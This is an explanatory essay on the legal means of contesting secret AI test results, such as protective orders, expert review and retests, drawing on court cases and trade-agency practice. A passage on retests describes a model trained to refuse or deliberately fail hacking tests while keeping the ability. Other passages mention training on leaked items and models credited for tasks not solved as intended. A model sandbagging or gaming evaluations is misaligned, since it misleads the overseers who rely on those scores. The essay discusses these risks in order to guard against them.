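# Contesting secret AI test results through protective orders, cleared counsel and special advocates

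## What a secret AI test is, and how law handles evidence one side may not see

In a secret AI test, the tester does not show the questions to the company that built the model. The tester runs the model on the questions, scores the answers and reports the result. An item is a question or task together with the rule for scoring it. A secret test set is a collection of items that the tester withholds from the developers whose models it tests. Government agencies, universities and private firms all run secret tests.

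The score often has few consequences, but a legal problem arises when the test leads to an adverse finding, an official conclusion against a model or its developer. The developer may want to dispute the finding, but much of the evidence that would settle the dispute is in test items it may not read. Courts and agencies faced this problem long before AI, in cases about trade secrets, intelligence reports and ordinary exam questions. They developed several procedures, which differ mainly in who may read the evidence on behalf of the excluded party.

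### Why evaluators keep items secret

The most common reason for keeping a test secret is contamination. Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test's items and answers are in that text, a model can score well by recalling them, and the score no longer measures the ability being tested. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a small comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Safety tests have the same weakness. A developer could train a model to refuse the dangerous requests that a test contains, and the model might still answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

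Test questions are harder to keep secret from an AI developer than from a student. Someone who sits the SAT, the US college admissions test, remembers a few questions afterwards. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the evaluator has to send every question there, and the developer can log them all. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" portion of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and never on the fully private portion. When a test is run this way, the developer may have the questions in its logs, and their secrecy depends on its promise not to look at them.

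Other items are dangerous in themselves. An evaluator testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network needs realistic break-in tasks and correct solutions to grade against. Bucknall and colleagues note that a leak of such a test set could have large consequences for national security. Some items are classified, as in the US government's cyber benchmark.

These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Contamination occurs when test items reach training data, so showing them to an outside statistician bound to confidentiality does little damage, and the risk no longer matters once the evaluator retires the item. With a hazardous item, every extra reader adds some risk, and the item remains hazardous after it is retired. A developer seeking access can therefore fairly ask which reason applies to which items.

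### NIST's sequestered tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, opened a programme of secret tests called *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* in the summer of 2026. Developers who volunteer submit their models for testing in a sequestered environment on "blind data", which NIST holds and the developers do not see. In its road map, NIST (2026) gives contamination as one reason for withholding the data and adds that some data is unsuitable for public distribution. Outside organisations can supply a dataset and a task, provided nobody else has access to the data. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material.

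NIST's *AITE Overview* shows how much an evaluator can publish while withholding the test items. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. One test has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and NIST scores it by mean squared error. Another has 10,000 trials on images of human genome variants, scored by average error rate. In the third, a model must recognise emergencies in 3,000 trials of public-safety imagery. NIST scores that test with a detection cost function, which typically combines misses and false alarms into one weighted figure. NIST publishes a plan for each test, and in its road map it promises scores for each named model, with measures of uncertainty. It also warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

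A developer who dislikes these terms can decline to take part, but that does not always prevent a test. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download the model, so CAISI could run it without DeepSeek's help. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months.

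Some of the gap came from tests that outsiders cannot read. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, the model solved 74% of tasks, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. Contamination of the public test would explain why the model did so much worse on the private one. But PortBench may also be harder for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by a similar amount, from 73% on the public test to 41% on the private one. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need the test items, or at least the fuller description of PortBench that CAISI said it would release later.

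Even an outline of the test may be unavailable. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

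### What can be wrong with a result

A developer might object that:

- individual items are flawed;
- the scoring contains errors;
- the evaluator tested the wrong version of the model, or ran it with the wrong settings;
- there are too few items to support the conclusion;
- the threshold between an acceptable and an unacceptable score is badly chosen;
- the test does not measure what it claims to measure.

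CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, published an international guide. The guide does not cover how to construct tests or interpret results, so a developer disputing either will find little in it to cite.

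Version and settings are the easiest matters for a developer to contest from outside, because it knows its own model and needs only a record of which version the evaluator ran and how. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would show which one was tested without revealing anything about the model's design. Settings can change a score considerably. CAISI says that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, the software around the model and the amount of text the model may produce. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to rule out a configuration error. A developer could ask for that check in any dispute, since it exposes no secret test items.

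The uncertainty in a model's score depends partly on the number of test items. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent items, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side. For a model that solves half the items, the interval is roughly 35–65% with 40 items, 46–54% with 641, and 49–51% with 10,000. Items that closely resemble one another provide less information than the same number of independent items, so the true uncertainty may be greater. An evaluator who claims that the model would score about 50% on all items of the kind needs a larger margin than one who claims only that it scored 50% on these items, because a different draw could have been easier or harder. NIST tested statistical models for estimating this uncertainty on 22 language models and three common benchmarks, and found that the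 statistical models often measured it more precisely than current techniques.

A developer can also contest a threshold if the evaluator discloses it and gives a reason for it. Suppose an agency treats any score above 50% on a hacking test as dangerous. The developer can ask what evidence connects 50% with real attacks, and can point out that a score of 54% on 40 items is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design (what the test is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does so) public. This division is sensible for a leaderboard but fits a legal dispute badly, because it keeps scoring thresholds and the method of combining item scores private, and a developer facing an adverse finding would need both.

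An outsider can partly dispute whether a secret test measures what it claims to measure. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades, and a critic can attack those studies without seeing a question. An AI evaluator could likewise publish evidence that its hacking test predicts success against real systems. But an outsider cannot check whether the questions match their public description, and a test described as measuring general reasoning may consist largely of programming puzzles.

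A developer cannot find flawed items and scoring errors from a percentage score, so somebody has to read the test material. CAISI searched its own records in 2025 and found that several models had received credit on a cybersecurity test, some of whose tasks were not public, for tasks they had not solved in the intended way. These errors raised the models' scores, which hurts the developer when the test measures dangerous abilities. CAISI found them by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each model did, and its review worked better when it had the intended solutions. It also found instructions that were ambiguous or missing a rule, so a score could partly reflect how a model had interpreted the rules.

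A developer that cannot see the whole test can partly make up for this in other ways. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators with private tests share their configurations and review methods, and suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks. The subset is useful to the extent that it is representative, which the developer has to take on trust if the evaluator chooses it. Another option is a retest with new items of the same kind and difficulty. A retest can show that the first result was a fluke or depended on a few bad items, but it will repeat any error caused by a faulty scoring rule that both tests share.

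### Who may read the evidence

A protective order lets named people see confidential evidence and limits what they may do with it. Under its stricter attorneys'-eyes-only tier, outside lawyers and often approved experts see the evidence, but their client does not. An agency can issue an administrative protective order in its own proceeding, without a court. In an in camera review, the judge inspects the evidence privately. The review is ex parte when one side presents the material in the other's absence. For classified evidence, a party may have cleared counsel, its own lawyer with a security clearance. In a closed material procedure, used chiefly in Britain, the court relies on evidence that one party and its own lawyers never see. A special advocate represents that party's interests in the closed hearing. The advocate is a security-cleared lawyer whom the party does not instruct in the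 ordinary way.

The table gives the usual position under each, though individual orders vary.

| Procedure | The party | Its own lawyer | Its expert | Appointed advocate | The judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary protective order | Named employees | Yes | Yes, if approved | None | Yes |
| Attorneys'-eyes-only | No | Outside lawyers | Often, if approved | None | Yes |
| Administrative protective order | Usually no | Yes, if approved | Often, if approved | None | Agency first, then any reviewing court |
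| In camera and ex parte review | No | No | No | Usually none | Yes |
| Cleared counsel | No | Yes, with clearance and permission | Only with clearance and permission | None | Yes |
| Closed material procedure | No | No | Usually no | Special advocate | Yes |

For an AI test, expert access to the evidence probably matters most. A good lawyer can spot a missing record or an unexplained threshold, but is unlikely to notice that a program has graded a hacking task wrongly. A party that sees none of the secret evidence may still receive a gist, a summary detailed enough for it to answer the case. European Union rules now extend to findings on AI models. They start from access to the file, the right of a company under investigation to see the evidence the Commission holds.

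### The balance in Mathews v. Eldridge

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a general constitutional test for how much procedure the government owes someone in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the government stopped his disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing. The Court weighed the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It held that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough.

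The Court's reasons are relevant to secret tests because they rested partly on access to the evidence. The Court thought the risk of error fairly low because the decision usually depended on standard medical reports, which people can discuss well in writing. Eldridge could not personally read the medical reports in his file, a rule the Court called a "curious limitation", but any representative he chose could, even a friend. The agency also had to give him its provisional reasons and a summary of the evidence. People who appealed could submit new evidence, which led to fresh medical examinations in roughly 30% to 40% of appealed cases in fiscal 1973. The Court said the essence of due process is "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

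The balance applies only when the government deprives someone of liberty or property. An order to stop selling a model is much more likely to qualify than a low place on a voluntary leaderboard, which probably does not. Such an order affects a large interest of the developer, and the risk of error is higher than with a routine medical report because AI testing methods are new and outsiders cannot see some mistakes. The government's interest in keeping test items out of training data weighs heavily against showing them to the developer's engineers, but much less against showing them to an independent expert under a protective order or rerunning the test. If the items are hazardous or classified, the government's interest weighs against showing them to almost anyone new.

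## Detroit Edison v. NLRB: a secret aptitude test and an offer to show it to a psychologist

In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an employer did not have to give a secret aptitude test directly to the trade union disputing its results, because doing so would not protect the test's secrecy well enough. The employer had offered to show the test to a psychologist of the union's choosing, but the union had refused. The case resembles a dispute over a secret AI test because the employer, like most AI evaluators, kept its questions secret so that people could not see them before taking the test, which would stop it from working.

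### The grievance

Detroit Edison, an electricity company in Michigan, used the test to choose workers for the job of Instrument Man B, who installed, repaired and calibrated the instruments in a power plant. The company's industrial psychologists had validated the test by giving it to people already in the job and comparing their scores with supervisors' ratings. In the late 1960s, after engineers complained that the test was a poor way to choose workers, the psychologists studied it again, dropped one part and set a single passing score of 10.3. They kept the papers in their own offices and did not show even management the questions or numerical scores. But they would go through the questions and answers with any examinee who asked.

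In 1971, ten workers at the company's plant in Monroe applied for six openings. All ten failed the aptitude test, and the company eventually filled the jobs with people from outside the group the union represented there. Under the union's contract, seniority decided promotions unless candidates' abilities differed significantly. The union argued that the new testing procedure was unfair and took the dispute to arbitration.

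The union asked for the questions, the applicants' answer sheets and their scores. The company refused but supplied its validation studies and an outside consultant's report on its testing. During the arbitration it added sample questions, details of the scoring and a list of raw scores without names. It also offered to release the score of any applicant who consented, but the union did not ask the applicants for consent.

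The arbitrator decided the dispute on this material. He found the test reliable and a good predictor of job performance. But he concluded from the company's own validation statistics that a passing score of 10.3 excluded some people who would probably have succeeded. He ordered the company to let the three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3 show that they had other qualifications, and one of them won a promotion.

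The union therefore won the part of its case about the threshold without seeing the test. An AI developer could do the same if the evaluator disclosed its threshold and the study behind it. The arbitrator also thought the lack of access had not harmed the union's case. That is hard to judge, because nobody acting for the union had read the questions and could point out any flaws in them.

### The Labor Board's order

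The union had also complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the law on collective bargaining. US employers must give a union the information it needs to represent workers. At the Board's hearing, the company offered to give the test and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice, who would have to keep them secret. The union objected that it should not have to "employ an outsider" for ordinary union work.

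The Board's administrative law judge, who heard the evidence, preferred the company's proposal. He agreed that the union could not look for bias in the questions or check the scoring without the papers, but he thought only a professional could analyse them properly.

The Board disagreed and ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, which could decide for itself whether to hire a psychologist. Under the order, the union could use the test only to pursue the grievance. It could not copy the test or reveal the questions to past or future examinees, or to anyone other than the arbitrator who might pass them on. Afterwards it had to return every copy. A federal appeals court enforced the order.

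The Supreme Court found these limits too weak. It said they were "only as effective as the sanctions available to enforce them", and it doubted that any sanctions were available. The union had not been a party to the case in which the appeals court enforced the order, and an injunction generally binds only the parties and people acting with them. If the union violated the limits, a court might be unable to hold it in contempt.

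The Court was also concerned about accidental leaks, which, according to Justice White's dissent, both the company and the majority regarded as the main danger. Sanctions do little about accidents. A union officer who leaves the test on a desk has not defied the court, but the test may still be compromised.

The government's lawyer, who was defending the Board, had helped the company's case by acknowledging a strong public policy against disclosing employment tests. He also acknowledged that the US Civil Service Commission, which then ran federal hiring, had obtained protective orders allowing only lawyers and professional psychologists to see its own tests. The company was proposing a similar restriction.

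The Court ruled only on the form of disclosure. It could not consider the objection that the questions were irrelevant, because the company had failed to raise it before the Board. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without ordering review by a psychologist, though White thought it had tacitly endorsed the idea. *Detroit Edison* is therefore good authority for refusing direct disclosure when a safer route exists, but weak authority for a developer who claims a right to have an expert read the test.

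### Named scores

The Court ruled separately on the scores with names attached, and the company won that issue six to three. Justice Stevens, who thought both issues close, sided with the company on the scores but not on the questions.

The company withheld the scores to protect the applicants' privacy. It had promised to keep examinees' results confidential, and it presented evidence that earlier disclosures had led to harassment of low scorers, some of whom had left. The union could have obtained the scores by asking for consent from ten people it was already acting for. The Court considered this a minimal burden and refused to hold that a union's interest in relevant information always outweighs all other interests.

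White replied that there was little left to protect, because everyone knew that all ten applicants had scored below 10.3 and, after the arbitrator's decision, that seven had scored below 9.3. The company had not shown that any of the ten objected. If some refused, the union would not be able to compare scores with the applicants' backgrounds to look for signs of bias.

A developer that asks for its own model's score raises no privacy problem of this kind. The problem returns if the developer alleges that the evaluator graded rival models more generously, because the developer then needs the rivals' results on each item. The evaluator could ask the rivals for consent or remove the models' names. Without the names, an expert could still check the arithmetic but would find it much harder to detect favouritism towards a particular company.

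### The case for trusting the union

On the test questions, White argued mainly that Congress had left such judgments to the Board. He also thought the Board's judgment was sound, for several reasons. The union had represented some employees since about 1943 and would not want to ruin that relationship. If it leaked the test, the Board might let the company be much more secretive in future disputes. A leak would also hurt union members who could have passed honestly. Everyone had treated the issue seriously, so White saw no reason to expect carelessness.

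He also objected to showing the test to a psychologist instead of the union. Congress had made the union the workers' representative, and the company's proposal would turn an outsider into "a partner, if not primary actor" in disputes over promotion. The union might not need a psychologist to see what was wrong with a question, and the fee might deter it from asking for the test.

White is more persuasive about the psychologist than about leaks. Most of his reasons for trusting the union concern deliberate disclosure, while the majority worried more about accidents. But an expert reviewer does have drawbacks beyond the fee. People who repaired instruments every day might have noticed that a question had nothing to do with the work, where a psychologist might have missed it. Likewise, a developer's engineers know how their model tends to misread instructions, which an outside expert would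 have to learn.

### An AI developer in the union's position

To exploit a leak, the union would have had to pass the questions to workers, who would have had to remember the answers. An AI developer builds the system being tested, so it can put leaked items straight into a model's training data or use them to write thousands of similar ones, and every later version of the model may benefit. White's argument about incentives is also much weaker here. A leak would have set some union members against others, but a developer has no such internal division and may gain a great deal from a better score.

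A developer is a safer recipient than the union in one respect. It would normally be a party to the case, so a court could punish it for breaking a protective order. The Supreme Court doubted that a court could do the same to the union.

But somebody would first have to prove the breach, which can be difficult even with human examinees. The American Board of Internal Medicine accused a doctor of passing exam questions to a test-preparation company and sued him for copyright infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Board's Loss Upheld in Test-Question Copyright Appeal* (2026) reported that the board lost and that an appeals court upheld the result in January 2026. The board had the doctor's emails to the company's owner but failed to show that he had obtained its 2007 and 2008 test materials and copied them in those emails. It had not registered its 2009 questions in time to claim statutory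 damages, which a court can award without proof of the actual loss. An AI evaluator may have no emails and may see only that the next version of a model scores higher, which would also happen if the model had improved.

An expert intermediary is therefore easier to justify with an AI developer than it was with the union, at least as a way to prevent leaks. The administrative law judge's other reason for using one, that laypeople could not analyse the test, does not apply to a company with many machine-learning researchers. White's concern about the fee matters little for a large developer, though it could matter for a university group or a small firm.

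Review by one side's expert would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer proposes an expert, and the evaluator may object, for example because the expert also works on training models.
2. The expert signs a confidentiality agreement or becomes subject to a protective order, and then reads the items, the scoring rules and the transcripts on the evaluator's premises or computers.
3. The expert tells the developer what kinds of error there are and how much they matter, without describing the items. The report might say that eleven answer keys are wrong and that correcting them lowers the score from 54% to 49%.
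4. The evaluator and the judge or agency receive a confidential version with the details.

This procedure can reveal flawed items and scoring errors, much as defence experts have found faults by reading the secret source code of forensic software. It also lets the developer choose its own expert, as the company's offer let the union choose the psychologist.

Choosing an expert is harder now than it was in 1971. Detroit Edison's psychologists considered themselves bound by their profession's published standards to keep tests secret, and the union's psychologist would not be seeking the Instrument Man job. But someone qualified to review an AI test may well join a developer a year later. An agreement could bar the expert from training or tuning models for some period, but fewer good experts will accept the work if the bar is stricter.

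### Contested medical licensing scores

Testing bodies can also deal with a disputed result by testing the person again. This happened in a 2024 dispute over the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams called Steps that doctors take to qualify for a US licence. On 31 January 2024, the USMLE programme announced that it had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal". It was voiding the scores of a group of examinees and would require them to take new exams. It added that highly irregular patterns can indicate that examinees had seen exam content beforehand.

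The evidence was statistical. In answers to common questions that June, USMLE (2024) stated that every flagged examinee's performance data contained irregularities that normal testing would produce less than once in 100 million cases. If that figure is right, luck is not a plausible explanation. But the figure is not the probability that a flagged examinee was honest, and it depends on what the analysts assumed about normal testing. For example, candidates who had studied with the same teachers and the same lawful practice questions might give the same right and wrong answers more often than a model of unconnected candidates would predict. A statistician acting for the examinees would need the method and the data to find out whether the programme had allowed for this.

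The examinees had no right to either under the special rules that USMLE (2024) adopted for the group. Each was to receive a notice explaining why the programme had questioned the score, and had fifteen days to reply. An examinee could send a written explanation and documents to a committee of staff from the organisations that sponsor the exam. The committee would also consider the examinee's performance data, but the rules did not require anyone to show the examinee the data, the questions or the analysis. An examinee who lost could appeal to another committee, which would overturn the decision only if it was clearly contrary to the weight of the evidence. The appeal could not include new documents, and the examinee could not appear before either committee.

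The programme could probably have shown more without exposing any questions. An expert can check much of a statistical analysis from a table that lists the answer given, the correct answer and the response time for each numbered question. The equivalent for an AI test would be a list of the model's result on each numbered item, without the item text. A developer could use it to check the total and see whether a few items decided the outcome.

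On 12 February, Latika Giri, a doctor from Kathmandu, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops and administers the exam. MDedge's *Nepali IMG Sues NBME for Invalidating USMLE Scores in Cheating Scandal* reported her claim that NBME had broken its own procedures by voiding scores before hearing from the examinees. She also claimed that NBME had discriminated against Nepali doctors in violation of the Civil Rights Act, and she asked the court to restore the scores while the case continued.

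The lawsuit produced a fuller account of the statistics, but it came late. The court docket in MaroonMed's *Giri v. National Board of Medical Examiners (1:24-cv-00410)* shows that NBME filed a declaration by Daniel Jurich, with three exhibits, on 18 February, eighteen days after the programme announced that it was voiding the scores. Giri's lawyers had 24 hours to answer it, on a timetable based on the parties' own agreement. Judge Christopher Cooper heard argument on 21 February and refused to restore the scores of the 832 affected test-takers. Two days later he also refused to extend the deadline for replying to the notices.

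He dismissed the case in January 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), Giri and a second doctor, Swechha Shrestha, had given up their claims by signing release forms before they filed an amended complaint, and in any event had not stated a valid discrimination claim. Neither ground required the judge to decide whether the statistics were sound.

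### What a retest can settle

The examinees could take a free retest, either right away without contesting the decision or after losing a review. In its rules for the group, USMLE said that questioning a score did not necessarily imply misconduct. But an examinee who failed the retest or ignored the notice faced a three-year suspension from all the Steps, and failing again after the suspension meant a permanent ban. The programme scheduled the first Step 1 retest for 14 August 2024, more than six months after it announced that it was voiding scores. Passing would not restore the old result. USMLE explained in its answers to common questions that the transcript would always show the first score as unavailable and list the new one separately.

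A retest suits a testing body that wants to protect its questions, because the body gets a new measurement without showing anyone the old test or defending its statistical method. An honest examinee who still knows the material can regain a valid score without hiring a statistician or a lawyer.

But the retest did not settle the dispute between the examinees and the programme over whether the first scores were genuine. Someone who had cheated in 2023 could pass after studying for six months, and an honest examinee could fail because they had forgotten the material, particularly on Step 1 if they had taken it years earlier. The retest also could not make up for the time examinees lost while their scores were unavailable.

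A retest can be better evidence about a model than about a person, because a person may forget or study between tests, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. If the evaluator suspects that the developer trained the model on leaked test items, it can run the same version on new items of equal difficulty. A large fall in the score would support the suspicion, and a similar score would count against it. The evaluator has to confirm that it is testing the same version with the same settings. If the developer has changed the model, a retest may justify lifting a restriction on the new version, but it does not show that the finding about the old one was wrong.

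Retests are less convincing when the developer wants a low score, because it is easier to fail a supervised exam on purpose than to pass one without knowing the subject. If an agency finds a model dangerously good at hacking, the developer could train it to refuse hacking tasks or do badly on them while most of the underlying ability remained. The agency should therefore retest the original version, preferably on its own computers, and read the transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate failure.

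A retest can also disclose test items. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator may never be able to safely reuse the items from each retest. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand how many retests to allow and how to combine the results, because a developer with unlimited attempts may eventually get a favourable score by luck.

The developer and the evaluator can combine a retest with expert review, since the two methods catch different mistakes. An expert who reads the scoring program and the transcripts may find a scoring error that a retest would repeat. If the original items were sound but happened to suit the model unusually well, the expert may find nothing wrong, but a retest with new items would reveal the problem.

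## Royal Brush v. United States: evidence shown to lawyers under a protective order

In *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023), U.S. Customs and Border Protection (Customs) had found that a pencil importer was evading duties, relying partly on figures and photographs it withheld from the importer. Customs had not offered a safe way to have this evidence examined, as Detroit Edison had for its test. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that withholding the evidence violated due process, and that Customs could have kept it confidential by releasing it under a protective order.

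### The pencils

The United States charges antidumping duties on certain Chinese pencils to offset prices it considers unfairly low. In February 2018, Dixon Ticonderoga, a rival importer, complained to Customs that Royal Brush was avoiding these duties by shipping Chinese pencils through the Philippines and passing them off as Philippine-made.

A Customs attaché visited the Philippine manufacturer, took photographs and reported "a clear story line of repacked Chinese pencils". Customs gave Royal Brush a copy of the report with every photograph removed. In November, Customs inspected the factory again and calculated that it could not have made all the pencils that importers had attributed to it that year. Royal Brush's copy of the second report omitted the production figures and the conclusion about the factory's capacity.

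Royal Brush tried to submit rebuttal evidence. At that stage, the rules allowed this only if Customs had added "new factual information". Customs decided that its report merely checked data it already had, so it accepted written arguments but no evidence. In May 2019, it found that Royal Brush had evaded the duties, which exposed the company to penalties of up to the full domestic value of the goods.

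Royal Brush appealed to the U.S. Court of International Trade, which ordered Customs to summarise what it had removed. Customs replaced the photographs with descriptions such as "photo of sign" and "photo of a different sign", and the production figures with the word "number". The court accepted these summaries. Royal Brush's lawyers read both reports in full under the court's own protective order, but they had not been able to use them while Customs was deciding the case. An AI developer would be in a similar position if an agency told it that its model had solved "[number]" hacking tasks and described each one as "network task".

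### Why the importer won

The Federal Circuit relied on the principle from *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can try to show it is untrue. The court also compared the case to *Ohio Bell* (1937), in which a state commission ordered a telephone company to pay refunds based on price trends it had never shown the company. The court described the disclosure requirement as the outcome of the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and knew of no decision that exempted confidential business information from it.

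The government argued that Royal Brush had not shown that the missing information would have helped its case. The court ruled that a party need not show this when an agency has relied on new and material information that it withheld. This part of the ruling would help an AI developer, which would struggle to prove that a test question is flawed before anyone on its side has read it.

The ruling covers only evidence that the agency relied on. Royal Brush also wanted invoice details and the names of factory staff whom Customs had interviewed, but the court noted that the company had not identified where Customs used this information. An agency that bases a finding on an AI model's total score has arguably relied on every test question that contributed to that score. The developer would have a weaker claim to see questions that the agency wrote but did not score.

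The court also distinguished findings about one company from general rules. In 1933, the Supreme Court had let a tariff commission keep manufacturers' costs secret while it helped set a duty for all importers, because setting the duty was a legislative task. By the same reasoning, a developer has a better claim to the evidence behind a finding about its own model than to that behind a threshold for all models. The court acknowledged exceptions for state secrets and national security, which later cases have developed.

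The court thought a protective order would remove all the government's concerns about secrecy. An AI evaluator would probably disagree, because the court did not discuss accidental leaks, which had worried the Supreme Court in *Detroit Edison*. The court required only "an appropriate protective order", so an agency could accept *Royal Brush* and still insist on a stricter order, such as one that lets an expert read test items only on the agency's premises. The court also did not decide whether the importer's own staff could read the evidence.

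### The missing statute

The government's main defence was that Customs had no power to release the information to anyone acting for Royal Brush. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets "to any extent not authorized by law". Congress had expressly provided for protective orders in ordinary antidumping cases, but not in the Enforce and Protect Act of 2015, which governs evasion cases. Customs had not provided for them in its regulations either.

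The court answered that the Constitution is also law, so a disclosure required by due process is "authorized by law" and the Trade Secrets Act does not forbid it. Under the government's theory, an agency could escape its constitutional duties by never writing a rule on protective orders. The court called this "untenable on its face".

Customs also needed the power to bind whoever received the information. The court held that agencies, like courts, have inherent authority to manage their own proceedings, including the authority to issue protective orders unless a statute or regulation forbids them. An early House bill had required protective orders in evasion cases, but Congress left the requirement out of the final Act. The court did not treat the omission as a rejection of protective orders, because it found no explanation for it and no sign that Congress objected to them.

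An agency that tests AI models may likewise have no rule on protective orders. If the agency says it therefore cannot show anyone the test, a developer has a good answer in *Royal Brush*. But the Federal Circuit hears only certain kinds of cases, so another court could find its reasoning persuasive without having to follow it.

### What Customs changed

The Federal Circuit ordered Customs to give Royal Brush the production figures and photographs under a protective order and to let the company submit rebuttal evidence. The court did not decide whether the pencils were Chinese.

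The ruling also affected other importers. In a case about wooden cabinets, the government conceded that its handling of confidential information had not complied with *Royal Brush*, and the Federal Circuit sent that case back too, Trade Law Daily (2024) reported. Customs had opened 179 evasion investigations by the end of fiscal 2021, according to *Investigation of Claims of Evasion of Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2024), the U.S. Customs and Border Protection final rule that adopted protective orders.

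The rule took effect on 17 April 2024. Customs now issues an order in every evasion investigation where it has treated part of a party's submission as confidential, according to International Trade Today's *CBP Adds APO Process for EAPA Investigations* (2024). The order gives access to the parties' representatives, who are outside attorneys licensed in the US under the process described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Seeks to Improve Transparency in AD/CV Duty Evasion Proceedings*. A lawyers-only rule would be much less useful in an AI case, where access for experts matters most.

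Customs also kept a disputed timetable that lets it investigate an importer for about three months, and impose interim measures, before telling the importer about the investigation. It argued in the final rule that an earlier warning would let an evader change tactics. The trade court later held that this timetable denied importers a chance to be heard before Customs imposed significant duties, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CIT Rules Against CBP Regulations on EAPA Investigation Timelines* reported. An AI agency might similarly fear that a developer with advance warning would alter its model, but the agency could keep a copy of the tested version before giving notice.

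### An administrative protective order, step by step

US trade agencies have used protective orders for decades. In an ordinary antidumping case, the Commerce Department decides whether foreign companies are selling at unfairly low prices, and the U.S. International Trade Commission decides whether the imports harm American industry. Both agencies collect prices, costs and customer lists from competitors. The Commission also hears complaints under section 337 of the Tariff Act, many of them about imports that allegedly infringe patents.

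The Commerce Department's rule is in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, as *Access to business proprietary information*. The Commission describes its own terms in the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024). Together they show how an order works:

1. The agency issues the order early. Commerce does so within two business days of receiving a petition.
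2. Representatives apply on a standard form, explain why they qualify and accept the order's terms. Commerce generally admits no more than two independent representatives per party. It normally grants access within five days, but can take thirty if it doubts that someone is eligible.
3. The agency checks who the applicants are. The Commission admits lawyers, as well as economists and consultants who work under a lawyer's direction or regularly appear before it. In section 337 cases, technical experts can also apply, and the company that supplied the information can object to a particular expert.
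4. Approved readers use the information only for that case and any court review. In antidumping cases, they need written consent from the Commission and the supplier before discussing it with anyone else, including their client.
5. They lock the material away when they are not using it. The Commission tells them to avoid storing it on hard disks, because deleting a file may not destroy it, and to keep it off shared or cloud systems that unauthorised people can open.
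6. They mark confidential passages with brackets when they file a document, and prepare a public version without those passages.
7. They return or destroy every copy at the end. Each reader must personally certify this within 60 days, and a single certificate for the whole firm is not enough.

Through public summaries, the client can learn something about evidence that only its representatives can read. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Release of information provided by interested parties* requires Customs to summarise any confidential information that Customs itself adds to the record. A summary of a test item could name the skill it tests and the reason the model failed. The developer would learn much more from that than Royal Brush learned from "photo of sign".

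The restriction on discussing the evidence is a serious handicap, because an expert cannot quote a confusing instruction to the engineers who know how their model tends to misread instructions. An order could let the expert send questions for the engineers to the evaluator first, which would approve any that did not reveal the test items.

The rule on shared systems would need particular care in an AI case, because an expert who pasted test items into a commercial chatbot would be sending them to an AI company, possibly the one disputing the result. The order should name the software the expert may use.

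The Commission can bar someone who breaks a protective order in an antidumping case from practising before it for up to seven years, and can extend the bar to that person's colleagues and employer. It can also strike the party's briefs, issue a reprimand, or refer the matter to a federal prosecutor or a professional body. These penalties work best against people whose living depends on practising before the Commission. A ban would do little to deter a professor who reviews one AI test and never deals with the agency again, so the agency may need a contract with agreed damages or a court order.

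### Competitive decision-making

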